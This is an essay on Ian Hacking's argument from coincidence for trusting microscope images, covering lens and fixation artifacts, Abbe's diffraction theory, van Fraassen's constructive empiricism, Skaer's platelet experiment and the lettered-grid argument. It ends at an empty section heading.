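# The argument from coincidence for trusting what microscopes show

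## Why would anyone doubt what a microscope shows?

The argument from coincidence, from the philosophy of science, concerns when to trust an instrument. In the chapter *Microscopes* (1983), Ian Hacking argued roughly that if several instruments that work on unrelated physical principles show the same structure in a specimen, it would be a preposterous coincidence if the instruments had produced that structure themselves. Microscopes are a natural test case because nobody can lay a blood cell next to its picture and compare the two by eye. Hacking had in mind both working microscopists, who had long worried about pictures of things that are not there, and some philosophers, who doubted on different grounds that accepting the science of very small objects requires believing in them.

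### False structures from the lens and from the slide

An artifact is a feature of an image or result that comes from the instrument or the preparation of the specimen and was not in the specimen beforehand. Early lenses produced many artifacts. Polishing a lens by random rubbing gives it a spherical surface, which focuses rays far from the lens's axis at a different place from rays near it, so a point appears as a smear (spherical aberration). Glass also bends blue light more than red, which leaves a sharp red image on a blue blur, or the reverse (chromatic aberration). Pairs of lenses made from different kinds of glass, which correct the colour fault, existed by 1758, but microscopes that used them became popular only in the 1820s.

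In 1800 Xavier Bichat, the French anatomist whom many regard as the founder of histology, the study of tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. He wrote that when people look at something obscure, each sees it in his own way. Hacking thinks the ban was perfectly sensible, because so much of what those microscopes showed came from their own optics. But when Foland (2014), in *The Body through the Lens*, looked at modern samples through surviving eighteenth-century microscopes, some of them could show bacteria. According to Foland, critics seldom denied that the microscope revealed finer detail. They doubted that the detail was useful to medicine, since French physicians of the time cared about sensation and function in living tissue, and a magnified picture showed neither. However, what Foland saw often did not resemble the printed illustrations of the period, which suggests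 that observers drew a good deal of what they expected. Bichat's ban is therefore weaker evidence against the lenses than Hacking suggests, but his concern about observers was fair.

Globules are a better example. In the early nineteenth century, several anatomists reported that living tissue consists of tiny round bodies. An 1829 review of *Elements of General Anatomy* describes how these reports conflicted. A Dr. Edwards of Paris held that muscle, nerve, fibre and vessel are all built from spheres of the same diameter, while the anatomist Meckel described globules that varied in size, shape and colour from organ to organ and were absent from bone and cartilage. The reviewer thought that such conflict between equally able and honest observers cast suspicion on everything they had seen. Blood does contain small round bodies, so nobody could dismiss every globule. The argument went on into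 the 1860s. Hacking concludes that the globules were artifacts of the instrument. Wilk, in *Reconstructing the History of the Globule Hypothesis* (2014), is more cautious about the cause, and attributes to "some historians of science" the view that lens aberrations created the globules and better lenses got rid of them.

Preparing a specimen can distort what we see as much as a lens can. Most living matter is transparent, so nineteenth-century biologists began staining it with aniline dyes. Most of these dyes are poisonous, so the biologist sees a dead cell, quite possibly a damaged one, with structures that the treatment caused.

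The problem persists. Before imaging cells, biologists often "fix" them, usually with formaldehyde, which links proteins to one another and hardens the tissue. *Overexpressed Spindlin1 relocalizes to the nucleoli during fixation* reports an unusually clear case. The experimenters attached a fluorescent label to a protein, Spindlin1, and compared its brightness in the nucleoli (compact bodies inside the nucleus) with its brightness in the rest of the nucleus. In untreated cells the ratio was close to 1. After fifteen minutes in 4% formaldehyde at room temperature it was about 2. Cooling or warming the fixative lowered the ratio, and other fixatives weakened the effect, but a few cells showed it under every condition. Anyone who had looked only at the fixed cells would have reported that the protein gathers in the nucleoli.

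*When fixation creates fiction* describes a similar problem with the droplets that some proteins form inside cells. Irgen-Gioro and colleagues imaged such droplets before and after fixation and found that the fixative can make them shrink, grow, vanish or appear where there were none. The proteins keep their places if fixation is much faster than their movement in and out of the droplets. Better optics don't help with artifacts of this kind, because the false structure is physically on the slide before anyone looks. In both cases the experimenters could recognise the artifact because they had also looked at the cells alive.

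### What the image is an image of

Ernst Abbe, a physicist who worked with Carl Zeiss's optical workshop in Jena, discovered that a microscope does not work like a strong magnifying glass, as it had been natural to think until the 1870s. On that older view, light shines through the specimen, some parts absorb more of it than others, and the lenses enlarge the resulting pattern of light and dark. Abbe made the discovery because his own lenses performed worse than he had hoped. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Ernst Abbe* (2008), he had carefully corrected the aberrations of lenses that took in a fairly narrow cone of light, but they showed less detail than old, badly corrected lenses that took in a wide one.

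The explanation, which Abbe published in 1873, rests on diffraction, the spreading of light waves when they pass an edge or a narrow gap. Take a specimen of parallel lines a distance *d* apart. Part of the light goes straight through. The rest leaves in side beams, at the particular angles where waves from neighbouring gaps are in step, which happens when one wave has travelled a whole number of wavelengths further than the next. For the first side beam, at angle θ, that means

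*n d* sin θ = λ

where λ is the wavelength of the light and *n* the refractive index of whatever fills the space between specimen and lens (1 for air, about 1.5 for oil). The finer the lines, the wider the angle. Further up the tube the straight beam and the side beams meet again and interfere, and their interference is the image. If the lens is too narrow to catch even one side beam, the light it does collect carries no trace of the spacing, and the lines are simply missing from the picture. A lens that accepts light up to an angle α therefore cannot separate lines closer than

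*d* = λ / (*n* sin α)

or half that distance if the light strikes the specimen at a slant, so that the straight beam enters at one edge of the lens and a side beam at the other. With green light of 550 nanometres and a good oil-immersion lens, for which *n* sin α is about 1.4, the two limits come to roughly 390 and 200 nanometres. Helmholtz, in *On the Limits of the Optical Capacity of the Microscope* (1874), reached the same result by a separate route, and called the limit impassable.

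Even an ordinary light microscope works by recombining scattered waves. A president of the Royal Microscopical Society concluded that microscopic vision is unique and can't be compared with ordinary sight, and a standard American textbook repeated the remark for decades. Yet Abbe's discovery mostly did not shake people's trust in what they had seen. Hacking observes that microscopists had rightly believed much of what they saw while holding a wrong theory of how they saw it, which makes it doubtful that their confidence ever came from the theory.

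If an image need not copy what the eye does, an instrument can use any property of a specimen that affects a wave. Hacking takes from a biology textbook by E. M. Slayter the idea that an image is a map of interactions between the specimen and the radiation. Different microscopes map different interactions:

- A polarizing microscope places the specimen between two filters that together block all light. Any part of the specimen that rotates the light's plane of vibration shows up bright against the dark, as the fibres of striated muscle do without any stain.
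- Phase contrast microscopy picks up differences in refractive index. These leave the brightness of light unchanged and shift its waves slightly out of step. The instrument separates the direct light from the diffracted light and delays one of them, which turns the shifts into light and dark.
- In a fluorescence microscope the illuminating light is kept out of the picture. What remains is light that substances in the specimen, natural or added, give off at other wavelengths, so the image shows where those substances are.
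- A transmission electron microscope sends a beam of electrons through a thin specimen and shows which parts stop or scatter them.
- The acoustic microscope scans with sound pitched far above hearing, and responds to density, viscosity and flexibility.

### Where does observation stop?

In 1943 Gustav Bergmann concluded from the oddity of microscopic vision that microscopes do not show physical things. He wrote that all he saw through one was a patch of colour creeping across the field like a shadow over a wall, and that a shadow is not a physical thing. Maxwell, in *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962), answered that by this reasoning we do not observe physical things through opera glasses, spectacles or even windows. A person indoors could only infer that it was raining, and would have to raise the pane to observe it. Maxwell arranged the cases in a series, from looking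 through a vacuum to looking through a windowpane, glasses, binoculars, a low-power microscope and a high-power one, and found that any line between observing and theorising would be arbitrary. People may draw the line wherever it suits their purpose, but moving it does not change what exists, so Maxwell concluded that the distinction has no bearing on what is real.

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen rejected Maxwell's argument from this series. He counts a thing as observable if there are circumstances in which, were it present to us, we would perceive it without instruments. The moons of Jupiter are observable because a traveller who went close enough would see them with the naked eye, even though we need a telescope to see them from here. A blood platelet, one of the tiny bodies in blood that help it to clot, is not observable, because nobody can shrink to the size at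 which it would be visible. On this view, the move from a magnifying glass to even a weak microscope crosses a boundary, and what one sees in the microscope is an image. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains, van Fraassen can grant Maxwell that the boundary is blurred, because a vague word like "observable" remains useful as long as there are clear cases on either side. The blurred boundary does not show that the two ends of Maxwell's series are alike.

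The boundary matters to van Fraassen because of a view he named constructive empiricism. Scientific realists hold that science aims at a literally true account of the world, and that to accept a theory is to believe it is true. Constructive empiricists take the theory just as literally, but hold that accepting it requires believing only what it says about observable things. They may stay agnostic about the rest. Because the view is about the aim of science and doesn't restrict what individuals believe, a constructive empiricist can believe in platelets without being irrational, though that belief goes beyond what science requires.

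Critics find it strange that the boundary depends on human eyes. Norton, in *Constructive Empiricism* (2023), points out that migratory birds sense the earth's magnetic field. If people acquired that sense, they could count belief in the field as part of accepting physics. They cannot do so today on the basis of maps made with compass needles, even though the maps may well be more accurate than the new sense. Van Fraassen accepts consequences of this sort. He wrote that if the community of observers changes, so do the beliefs that go with accepting a theory. More recently, Dellsén, in *Expanding the Empirical Realm* (2024), argues from scientific practice that constructive empiricism cannot explain why scientists want to extend the limits of observation, since each extension only gives an adequate theory another chance to fail.

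Much of the dispute is about inference to the best explanation, which means concluding that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. For example, someone who finds the street, roofs and parked cars all wet concludes that it has rained. Realists argue the same way about science as a whole. They say that its successful predictions would be a miracle if the theories behind them were false, so the theories are probably true. Norton sets out two replies from van Fraassen. The first is that what counts as a good explanation depends on the interests of whoever is asking, which weakens the link between explanation and truth. The second is that the success of current theories needs no miracle, because scientists discard theories that fail and keep those that capture real regularities.

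### Two different doubts

Bichat and van Fraassen had different worries. Bichat's was about artifacts: he wanted to know whether a shape in the image belonged to the tissue or came from the way it was viewed. Van Fraassen's is about realism: he asks whether accepting the science of very small things commits anyone to believing in them. Someone can have either doubt without the other. A flawed telescope can put a false speck of light beside Jupiter, and the speck is an artifact even though Jupiter's real moons are observable by van Fraassen's standard. A firm realist also had good reason to reject the globules. And a constructive empiricist can agree with other scientists that the globules were artifacts and blood platelets are not, since accepting a theory includes working and talking within it.

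The meaning of "see" doesn't matter much either. Hacking concedes that a reader of van Fraassen could come to count whatever a light microscope shows as observable and still keep the rest of the anti-realist position. He aimed the argument from coincidence at the question about artifacts. He took it from his first experience in a laboratory, where his mentor had expected to prove that some small dots in blood platelets were artifacts of the electron microscope.

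## What did two microscopes show about blood platelets, and what follows?

The mentor was Richard Skaer, and the dots were dense bodies. They are called dense only because they block electrons, so they show up dark under an electron microscope without any stain. According to Hacking's *Microscopes*, biologists had noticed how the bodies moved and how dense they were at different stages of development or disease, and guessed that they did something important in the blood. But the bodies might have been artifacts of the electron microscope.

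### The same slice under two instruments

To find out, Skaer needed a second instrument that worked on a different principle and could show objects of about the same size. A fluorescence microscope was suitable because an electron microscope at low power shows about as much detail as a good light microscope, and dense bodies take up a fluorescent stain.

The experimenters fixed slices of platelets onto a tiny metal grid with a capital letter in each square, and photographed them in the electron microscope. They picked out the slices in which the dense bodies formed a striking pattern, prepared those with the fluorescent stain, photographed them again in the fluorescence microscope, and compared the two sets of pictures square by square. A platelet is only two to five micrometres across and looks much like its neighbours, so they needed the letters to find the same one twice. Whatever lay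 in square P in the first picture also lay in square P in the second.

The general structure of the cell and the bodies inside it were arranged in exactly the same way under both microscopes. After five minutes with the finished micrographs, Skaer was convinced that he had been wrong to expect artifacts.

Choosing striking patterns made the test harder to pass by luck, because an irregular cluster is much less likely to recur by accident than a single dot near the middle of a platelet. The experimenters chose the patterns from the electron micrographs before they had any fluorescence pictures, so their choice could not have created a match. Skaer's expectation also supports the result, because it would have biased him towards finding a mismatch. Bichat's worry about observers therefore has little force here.

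Hacking cites no published report of the experiment. Dupuis, Bordet and colleagues (2020), in *Platelet δ-Storage Pool Disease*, credit Skaer and colleagues with the first study to compare fluorescence and electron micrographs of the same platelets, in 1981, using a fluorescent drug called mepacrine as the stain. This may be the work Hacking had in mind, but it used whole platelets, and Hacking speaks of slices. Whole platelets would better explain the striking patterns, because a platelet holds only three to eight dense bodies and a thin slice would pass through few of them. The date is harder to reconcile, because by 1976 Skaer was publishing measurements of the calcium inside dense bodies, which would be odd for someone who still thought they were artifacts. Either Hacking watched earlier work, or Skaer's doubt was narrower than the story suggests.

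The technique is now called correlative light and electron microscopy. *Use of electron microscopy to study platelets and thrombi* (Tomaiuolo, Litvinov and colleagues, 2020) describes it as taking the light picture first and the electron picture second. Hacking's account has the opposite order, so damage from the electron beam could have affected both pictures. When engineers first tried to build an electron microscope, people expected the beam to fry any specimen. If the beam had scorched small spots into the slices and the stain had then collected there, the two pictures would have agreed and both would have been wrong. Mepacrine avoids this problem for dense bodies because it can mark them before any electron beam has touched them. According to *Super-resolution microscopy in the diagnosis of platelet granule disorders* (2017), it is a vital stain, meaning one that living cells take up.

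### Position and shape

The two pictures did not agree in every respect, because a light microscope cannot show the shape of something as small as a dense body. Dupuis and colleagues put the diameter of a mature one at about 150 nanometres, while Chen, Yuan and Li (2018), in *Sorting machineries*, give 200 to 300. The diffraction limit of an ordinary light microscope is about 200 nanometres at best. A glowing object smaller than that appears as a round blur whose width depends almost entirely on the lens and the wavelength. Even on the larger estimate, a dense body is about as wide as the finest detail the microscope can show.

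So the two images matched in the positions of the bodies. That is enough for Hacking's purpose, since he writes about arrangements and configurations. A light microscope can distinguish more than a hundred spots in a platelet three micrometres across, so even five or six bodies can be arranged in a very large number of ways.

The agreement between the two microscopes supports only a limited conclusion. Brian Bull first described the bodies in whole, unstained platelets in 1966, and reported that some were round and others were shaped like tadpoles. An ordinary fluorescence microscope would show both as round blurs, and would merge two bodies that lay very close together. The comparison therefore gives good reason to think that something is at each of the marked places. But only the electron microscope shows the tadpoles' tails, so the argument from coincidence does not support them.

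### What the bodies contain

People did not need to know what dense bodies were to be convinced by Skaer's pictures. Hacking thought that microscopy alone would never show what they were and that biochemists would have to find out, perhaps with an electron microscope joined to an instrument that identifies chemical elements.

Skaer and colleagues had already used such an instrument in *Platelet dense bodies* (1976). An electron microprobe aims a beam at one small spot, where each element gives off X-rays at characteristic energies. The heights of the peaks in the X-ray spectrum indicate how much of each element is present. In human dense bodies, the phosphorus peak was on average 1.2 times as high as the calcium peak. After the experimenters washed the platelets with fat-dissolving solvents, the ratio fell to 0.89. Comparison with standards of known composition gave about 1.76 phosphorus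 atoms per calcium atom. The dense bodies contained about 0.6 milligrams of calcium per hundred billion platelets, within the range other laboratories had published for all the calcium in platelets.

The guess that the bodies mattered in the blood was right. Biologists now usually call them dense granules, small compartments that store calcium, ATP, ADP and about 90% of the serotonin in the circulating blood. When a blood vessel is damaged, the granules fuse with the platelet's outer membrane and release their contents, which makes nearby platelets clump together and helps stop the bleeding.

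Calcium makes the granules opaque to electrons. Lau, Ferreira and colleagues explain in *Flow cytometry for the diagnosis of hereditary deficiency of platelet dense granules* that mepacrine binds to adenine nucleotides. If mepacrine was the stain in the experiment, the two microscopes responded to different substances as well as using different physics. A stray deposit of calcium would have darkened the electron micrograph without taking up the dye.

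### The argument from coincidence, step by step

Set out as premises and a conclusion, Hacking's reasoning about the dense bodies runs as follows:

1. Electron micrographs and fluorescence micrographs of the same slices show the same arrangement of bodies, time and again.
2. The transmission of electrons and the re-emission of light by a fluorescent stain have virtually nothing in common as physical processes.
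3. If the bodies were artifacts of these processes, two unrelated processes would have produced the same false arrangement again and again, which would be a preposterous coincidence.
4. Without some special reason to expect a coincidence of that size, nobody should believe that one has happened.
5. Therefore the bodies are structures in the platelet, and neither microscope produced them.

The fourth premise is only implicit in *Microscopes*. The argument depends mostly on the third, and Hacking does not quantify "preposterous". Repetition helps to justify the word, because three dots might line up once by luck but would not do so in slice after slice.

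The conclusion applies only to artifacts of the two microscopes. Both microscopes imaged the same slice, so any structure that fixing or cutting had created, like the false droplets that formaldehyde can cause, would have appeared in both pictures. This worry is small for dense bodies, because electron microscopists see them best in whole, unfixed, unstained platelets. Dupuis and colleagues report that fixing platelets with aldehydes darkens the rest of the platelet so much that the bodies become difficult or impossible to count.

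Hacking doesn't claim that every technique shows dense bodies, and later work shows how much the count can depend on the stain. *Super-resolution microscopy in the diagnosis of platelet granule disorders* reports an average of 3.5 dense granules per platelet in healthy people, counted with an electron microscope. The count rose to 6.8 under a fluorescence microscope that can resolve details of about 120 nanometres, with antibodies used to light up CD63, a protein in the granules' membrane. The paper does not treat the higher count as a problem, because CD63 also occurs in the platelet's lysosomes. If Skaer had used that marker, he would have found many fluorescent spots with no matching dense body under the electron microscope, and would have needed to know where else CD63 occurs to interpret them.

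Hacking does not regard the proof as conclusive. He compares it to seeing black patches on a tarmac road on a hot day. Someone who sees the patches in the same place from several angles concludes that they are puddles and not the familiar mirage. That person has a good reason but can still be wrong, as microscopists sometimes are.

He adds that nobody in a laboratory states the argument. People see the bodies in the same places in both sets of micrographs and are convinced. The numbered version is a philosopher's reconstruction of why Skaer was right to change his mind. It is useful because a bad comparison can also convince someone in five minutes. Anyone who doubts the result can ask whether the two pictures show the same slice and whether the two processes are really unrelated.

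### Four differences from the "cosmic accident" argument

Hacking's argument from coincidence could be confused with the realists' inference to the best explanation. Realists argue that the successful predictions of science would be a miracle, or a "cosmic accident", if its theories were false. Hacking gives four reasons for saying that his own argument is much more localised.

The cosmic accident argument usually starts from two vocabularies, one for what people observe and one for what a theory postulates. The observed things behave as if the postulated things caused their behaviour. "Dense body" doesn't depend on such a theory, since it means only something visible in an electron microscope without staining. The term has largely kept this meaning. Decades later, the experimenters who used CD63 still defined dense granules by their darkness in electron micrographs, and distinguished them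 from the larger class of structures that the antibody lit up.

Hacking also denies that he is explaining the dots when he says that some definite kind of thing, whose nature is unknown, is responsible for them in both pictures. This is the most doubtful of the four reasons, because anyone who prefers "the bodies are there" to "the microscopes happened to agree" does seem to be choosing between explanations.

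The third difference is that no theory here predicts a wide range of phenomena. The only evidence is a pattern of dots that appears in two kinds of picture. This protects the argument from a standard objection to realism, which Miller sets out in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*: many past theories were successful but false, so success is poor evidence that present theories are true. A conclusion that does not depend on a theory's success can survive when the theory fails. Hacking had heard of such a case from Heinz Post, who had written about pictures of ring-shaped molecules from a field emission microscope. People at first took the pictures for something like shadows. Physicists later decided that diffraction produced them, but everyone still treated them as correct pictures. The case shows that confidence in a picture can outlast the theory of how it arose, but it does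 not show that the confidence was justified.

Hacking thinks the fourth difference may be the most important. The cosmic accident argument is about realism, while his own is about artifacts. Everyone agrees that there are dots on the micrograph, and the only question is whether they come from the specimen or the instrument.

### Interfering with the specimen

Agreement between microscopes was only part of why Hacking trusted them. He thought philosophers had overemphasized looking, and that people learn to see with a microscope by doing things under it. In his view, someone who has never dissected a fruit fly under a microscope will not be able to tell its salivary gland from a speck of dust.

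His main example is microinjection. The experimenter makes a fine glass needle under the microscope, pushes it through the wall of a cell, and turns a screw on a plunger large enough to hold in the hand, which releases fluid into the chosen part of the cell. If the experimenter is clumsy, the cell bursts, which a pattern produced by the lens would not do. Each hand movement changes the image at the expected time and place, so a chain of ordinary mechanical causes connects the plunger, whose existence nobody doubts, to the structure in the image.

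The needle enters a whole cell, and Hacking describes no such operation on a dense body. But other kinds of interference have affected dense bodies in ways that make sense only if these bodies are in the platelet. Solvents that dissolve fats lowered the phosphorus reading in the microprobe. Activated platelets expel the contents of their granules. The strongest evidence comes from Hermansky–Pudlak syndrome, an inherited disease that causes albinism and a tendency to bleed. In the experiment with CD63, the electron microscope showed an average of 0.07 dense granules per platelet in three patients with the disease, against 3.5 in seven healthy people. The interference in this case was a mutation, and if the electron beam were producing the dots, they should have appeared in the patients' platelets too.

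Elsewhere in the same book, Hacking makes a stronger claim for things that scientists use as tools to study something else. His example is the electron, and his slogan, as Miller quotes it, is "if you can spray them then they are real". Dense bodies do not meet that standard, because Skaer was studying them, not using them to study something else. Miller finds it hard to say what kind of argument this is and considers five readings. On one of them, the experimenters' success would be a miracle if electrons did not exist. Hacking himself raised the objection that good experimenters may tend to treat whatever they think about as a real object. He replied that they do not believe in every entity their theories mention, only in those they use. Miller is not satisfied, because the tendency might apply to tools in particular. The objection has less force against microinjection, where the evidence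 is a burst cell that anyone at the eyepiece can see, whether or not they have this tendency.

*Microscopes* gives several other reasons to believe what microscopes show. Microscopists have become good at removing aberrations and recognising the artifacts that remain. They understand most of the physics behind their instruments, although Hacking thinks this contributes relatively little. Biochemists find that structures that look distinct under the microscope are also chemically distinct. Biologists know many modest generalisations that let them produce and control what they see.

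Without such knowledge, even a sharp picture may mean little. In March 1947 *Life* magazine put an electron micrograph on its cover as the first photograph of the gene. The molecular biologist G. S. Stent later remarked that the title made no sense, given how little anyone then understood about what a gene was. Skaer's pictures justified the conclusion that something was there, but they would have invited the same complaint if he had announced that they showed the platelet's store of serotonin.

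Nobody could compare the platelets with an original of known structure, but people had designed the lettered grid and knew what it should look like. Skaer's experiment used the grid only to locate the bodies, but Hacking also based a separate argument on it.

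## What does a grid that people made themselves add?

Van Fraassen imagines a traveller who could fly to Jupiter and see its moons with the naked eye. Hacking answers in *Microscopes* with the argument of the grid, which needs no such fantasy because people can shrink something they have already seen.

### From an ink drawing to a metal disc

To make the grid, people first draw a large version in pen and ink, with a letter in the corner of each square. They then shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the tiny picture. The result is a disc that is barely visible to the naked eye but can be held with tweezers. Under almost any microscope, the disc shows the same shapes and letters as the drawing.

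Hacking thinks nobody can seriously doubt that the disc has the structure of a lettered grid. A doubter would have to believe that the shrinking process turned the drawing into something other than a grid, and that a dozen kinds of microscope, built on unrelated principles, all make the result look like the original drawing. Hacking says only a "Cartesian demon" could make these thirteen physical processes produce that match. The demon is the all-powerful deceiver Descartes imagined to take doubt as far as possible.

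Hacking makes two arguments here without separating them. The first, that a dozen microscopes agree, is the argument from coincidence applied to a new specimen. The second is that he can trust what he sees "because we made the grid to be just that way", and someone with only one microscope could give that reason too.

### Testing a microscope on something known

Checking an instrument against a specimen of known structure is a form of calibration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, Hacking's appeal to different instruments is correct but incomplete, because sometimes only one type of apparatus can do the experiment. In those cases, experimenters can check that the apparatus reproduces known phenomena.

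A grid can also expose faults in the microscope. If a lens magnifies the edge of the field more than the centre, straight bars look curved. If the stated magnification is wrong, the squares come out the wrong size. Interference-contrast microscopes put lopsided fringes around objects, and Hacking notes that people can learn to disregard these fringes without knowing the theory that explains them. A known specimen such as a grid is good for learning this, because people can tell which edges belong to the metal.

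Skaer only had to see whether two pictures matched, but someone who calibrates with a grid must already know that the disc really carries the letters. Van Fraassen objected to the claim that they know this.

### The charge of circularity

Hacking says he trusts the manufacturing process because "we can check the results with the microscope". In his 1985 reply, van Fraassen objected that saying we made the grid that way assumes the process succeeded, which is what he and Hacking disagree about. Kusch (2015), in *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work*, explains why this reasoning is circular. We can know that the image is accurate only if the photographic reduction preserved the structure of the drawing, but part of our evidence that it did is that the microscope shows a grid.

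Kusch thinks the objection is sound, but notes that it did not persuade most readers or Hacking himself. Even Seager, who wants to strengthen van Fraassen's position, finds the reply "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying" in *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality* (1995).

One reason for the dissatisfaction may be that the check could have failed. A person who shrinks a drawing and looks at the result through a microscope might see a blur, or a letter in the wrong square. The letter P would look smeared or distorted if either the reduction or the microscope were bad and the other were good. A clean P therefore means that both worked, or that both failed in ways that cancel out.

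Errors of this kind can cancel. The camera that reduces the drawing has a lens, and so does a light microscope. If the camera bends straight lines outwards and the microscope bends them inwards by the same amount, the letters will look right even though the metal is warped. Map-makers used to view aerial photographs through a lens that matched the camera's, so that one distortion undid the other. The shrinking process and a light microscope are therefore not fully independent. But an electron microscope focuses its beam with magnets, and an acoustic microscope uses sound. Agreement among the microscopes does help the argument from manufacture here, because there is no reason to expect the faults of these two to undo the camera's.

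### Shrinking in steps

A better reply is to test the reduction and the microscope separately, at sizes where people can still see the grid with the naked eye. Magnus (2003), in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, takes this idea from the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account of Galileo. In 1610 Galileo had to show that the points of light he saw near Jupiter were not artifacts of his telescope. He could point it at a distant building, and anyone could then walk closer and check the details by eye. Magnus imagines a similar test with a series of grids, ranging from one that anybody can see clearly to one too small for even the keenest eyes.

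Suppose the lines of the drawing are 16 millimetres apart and each reduction halves the distance. After seven reductions they are 0.125 millimetres apart, close to the finest spacing the unaided eye can make out at reading distance. Anyone can compare each of these grids with the one before and see whether the pattern is unchanged. They can also check what the microscope shows of the last few grids against what they see by eye. The eighth reduction makes the spacing about 0.06 millimetres, too fine for the eye. By then the reduction process and the microscope have each passed tests that did not depend on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Hacking's own example in much this form, with a machine that makes grids of one shape in many sizes. In *Microscopes* he describes only the drawing and the finished disc.

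The series avoids the circularity, but it doesn't prove that the eighth grid is like the seventh. Magnus allows that a constructive empiricist can reasonably ask for a positive reason to think a method that works where we can check it will go on working where we can't. He answers that a microscope is the same object, made of the same glass, whether we use it to look at the date on a penny or at a paramecium, a single-celled creature that lives in ponds. This seems a good answer, because the limit of unaided sight is a fact about human eyes, and how the camera and the microscope work doesn't depend on it.

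Van Fraassen can still suspend belief about the tiny letters. Hacking's demon is a problem for someone who says that the disc is not a grid. Van Fraassen doesn't say that, so he doesn't have to explain how a dozen microscopes came to mislead everyone. He can believe that the disc exists, since people can see it and pick it up. He can also believe that whenever someone shrinks a drawing in this way and puts the disc under a microscope, an image like the drawing will appear, since the drawing and the image are both visible. Kusch defends the same kind of reply for microscopes in general. Where a realist finds a correlation between an image and a hidden structure, Kusch argues, a constructive empiricist can find one among observable things.

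Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, explains the difference with a tree reflected in water. We can look at both the tree and its reflection, and gather information about how the tree, the reflection and the viewer are placed. With a paramecium we can only postulate that such relations hold. The same is true of the eighth grid. Van Fraassen argues that reason doesn't compel belief in either. He has further objections to the idea that agreement among instruments must have a true explanation.

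He adds, though, that he would not much mind if readers gave up their agnosticism about the light microscope, as long as they remained agnostic about the electron microscope. Magnus doubts that they could stop there. The coarser features in an electron micrograph also show up in a light microscope, so anyone who trusts the light microscope can use it to check the electron microscope, up to the limit of what light can resolve. Beyond that limit, they can keep trusting the electron microscope for the same reason as before, which is that it is the same instrument, used in the same way.

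The stepwise test therefore gives a good reason to believe in the small letters without making agnosticism irrational. It is a much stronger answer to Bichat's doubt, because anyone who worries that the letters are artifacts of the microscope has to explain what goes wrong between the seventh grid and the eighth.

### From metal to tissue

The grid is hard, dry and opaque, and its letters are far larger than most things inside a cell. A dense body is hundreds of times narrower than a typical grid square. A light microscope could show every letter perfectly and still blur two nearby dense bodies into one.

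People have long objected that such tests are unlike the ordinary use of a microscope. Abbe studied the evenly spaced lines on diatoms, which are microscopic algae, and then even more regular artificial gratings. He inferred that his theory also held for irregular specimens. The 1916 edition of Simon Henry Gage's *The Microscope*, the standard American textbook, granted that some striking experiments supported Abbe, but objected that their conditions never occur in ordinary microscopy. But Abbe's inference was correct. A test specimen always differs from the real one in some way, so the objection must identify a difference that would change the result.

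Physicists had a similar dispute about Joseph Weber, who reported around 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with large metal bars. To calibrate such bars, experimenters gave them electrostatic pulses and measured the response. The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *Changing Order* (1985) that this need not have settled the dispute, because Weber could have questioned whether the pulses imitated gravitational waves well enough. Weber did suggest that the real pulses were longer than expected and that his own analysis was better at detecting them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Allan Franklin replies that the case is not typical, because in most experiments the test signal is clearly a good substitute, and where it is questionable, physicists work hard to show that it is adequate. The same issue arises for researchers who test a method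 on an artificial neural network in which they have planted known contents.

The important difference between metal and tissue is often how they are prepared. Magnus's point about the same instrument applies to the lenses and the beam, but not to what people do to a specimen before they put it under the microscope. In Skaer's experiment, the letters and the platelets appeared in the same photographs. Sharp letters were good evidence that the microscope was working, but no evidence that preparation had left the platelets unchanged.

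Brain tissue shows how large the effect of preparation can be. Measurements of ion concentrations, electrical resistance and diffusion indicate that fluid-filled gaps between cells make up about a fifth of the brain's volume. Yet standard electron micrographs show cells packed tightly together. In *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation*, Korogod, Petersen and Knott (2015) prepared mouse cortex in two ways to find out why. For some mice, they used the standard method of sending aldehyde fixatives through their blood vessels. For others, they quickly cut out a piece of tissue, froze it under high pressure, and embedded it in resin at low temperature. They stained both sets of samples with heavy metals and examined thin sections in a transmission electron microscope.

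| Measurement | Frozen | Chemically fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of volume between cells | 15.4% | 2.47% |
| Share of volume taken up by astrocytes | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Astrocyte covering around capillaries | 62.9% | 94.4% |
| Synapses per cubic micrometre | 0.63 | 0.87 |

Astrocytes are support cells that wrap around blood vessels and synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The chemically fixed cortex was also 16% thinner than fresh cortex and 18% shorter from front to back, with no change from side to side, so it had lost about 30% of its volume. This shrinkage explains most of the rise in synapse density, because the same synapses were now in a smaller space. It also means that the gaps between cells lost more than the table shows, about nine-tenths of their original volume.

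If someone had tested the same electron microscope on a lettered grid before looking at the chemically fixed samples, it would have shown the grid accurately. The aldehydes used to fix the samples would not have touched the grid, and they would not have shrunk its metal anyway. Anyone who relied on that test would still have wrongly concluded that brain cells have almost no fluid between them.

The fixative also produced a feature that anatomists use to classify synapses. In chemically fixed tissue, the small sacs of transmitter (vesicles) look flattened at inhibitory synapses, averaging about 41 by 28 nanometres, and round at excitatory ones. In the frozen tissue, all the vesicles were round. When Korogod and colleagues put chemically fixed tissue through the same freezing and low-temperature embedding, the flattened vesicles were still there, which points to the fixative and not the embedding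 as the cause. So the flat shape is an artifact, but a useful one, because the fixative flattens vesicles at only one of the two kinds of synapse.

Freezing causes its own damage. When Korogod and colleagues froze slices of brain, they could see the gaps clearly only within about 10 micrometres of the surface. Deeper in, ice crystals had disrupted the cells and left a fine lattice pattern. The main reason to trust what frozen tissue shows about the gaps is that it agrees with measurements made without a microscope. *Current Techniques for Investigating the Brain Extracellular Space* (2020) gives an average of 20% from electron microscopy of frozen tissue, in excellent agreement with measurements of how a small ion spreads after release into the brain. The review adds that some doubt about fixation remains, because nobody can check the electron micrographs against living tissue.

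## Can the agreement be accepted without believing in the structure?

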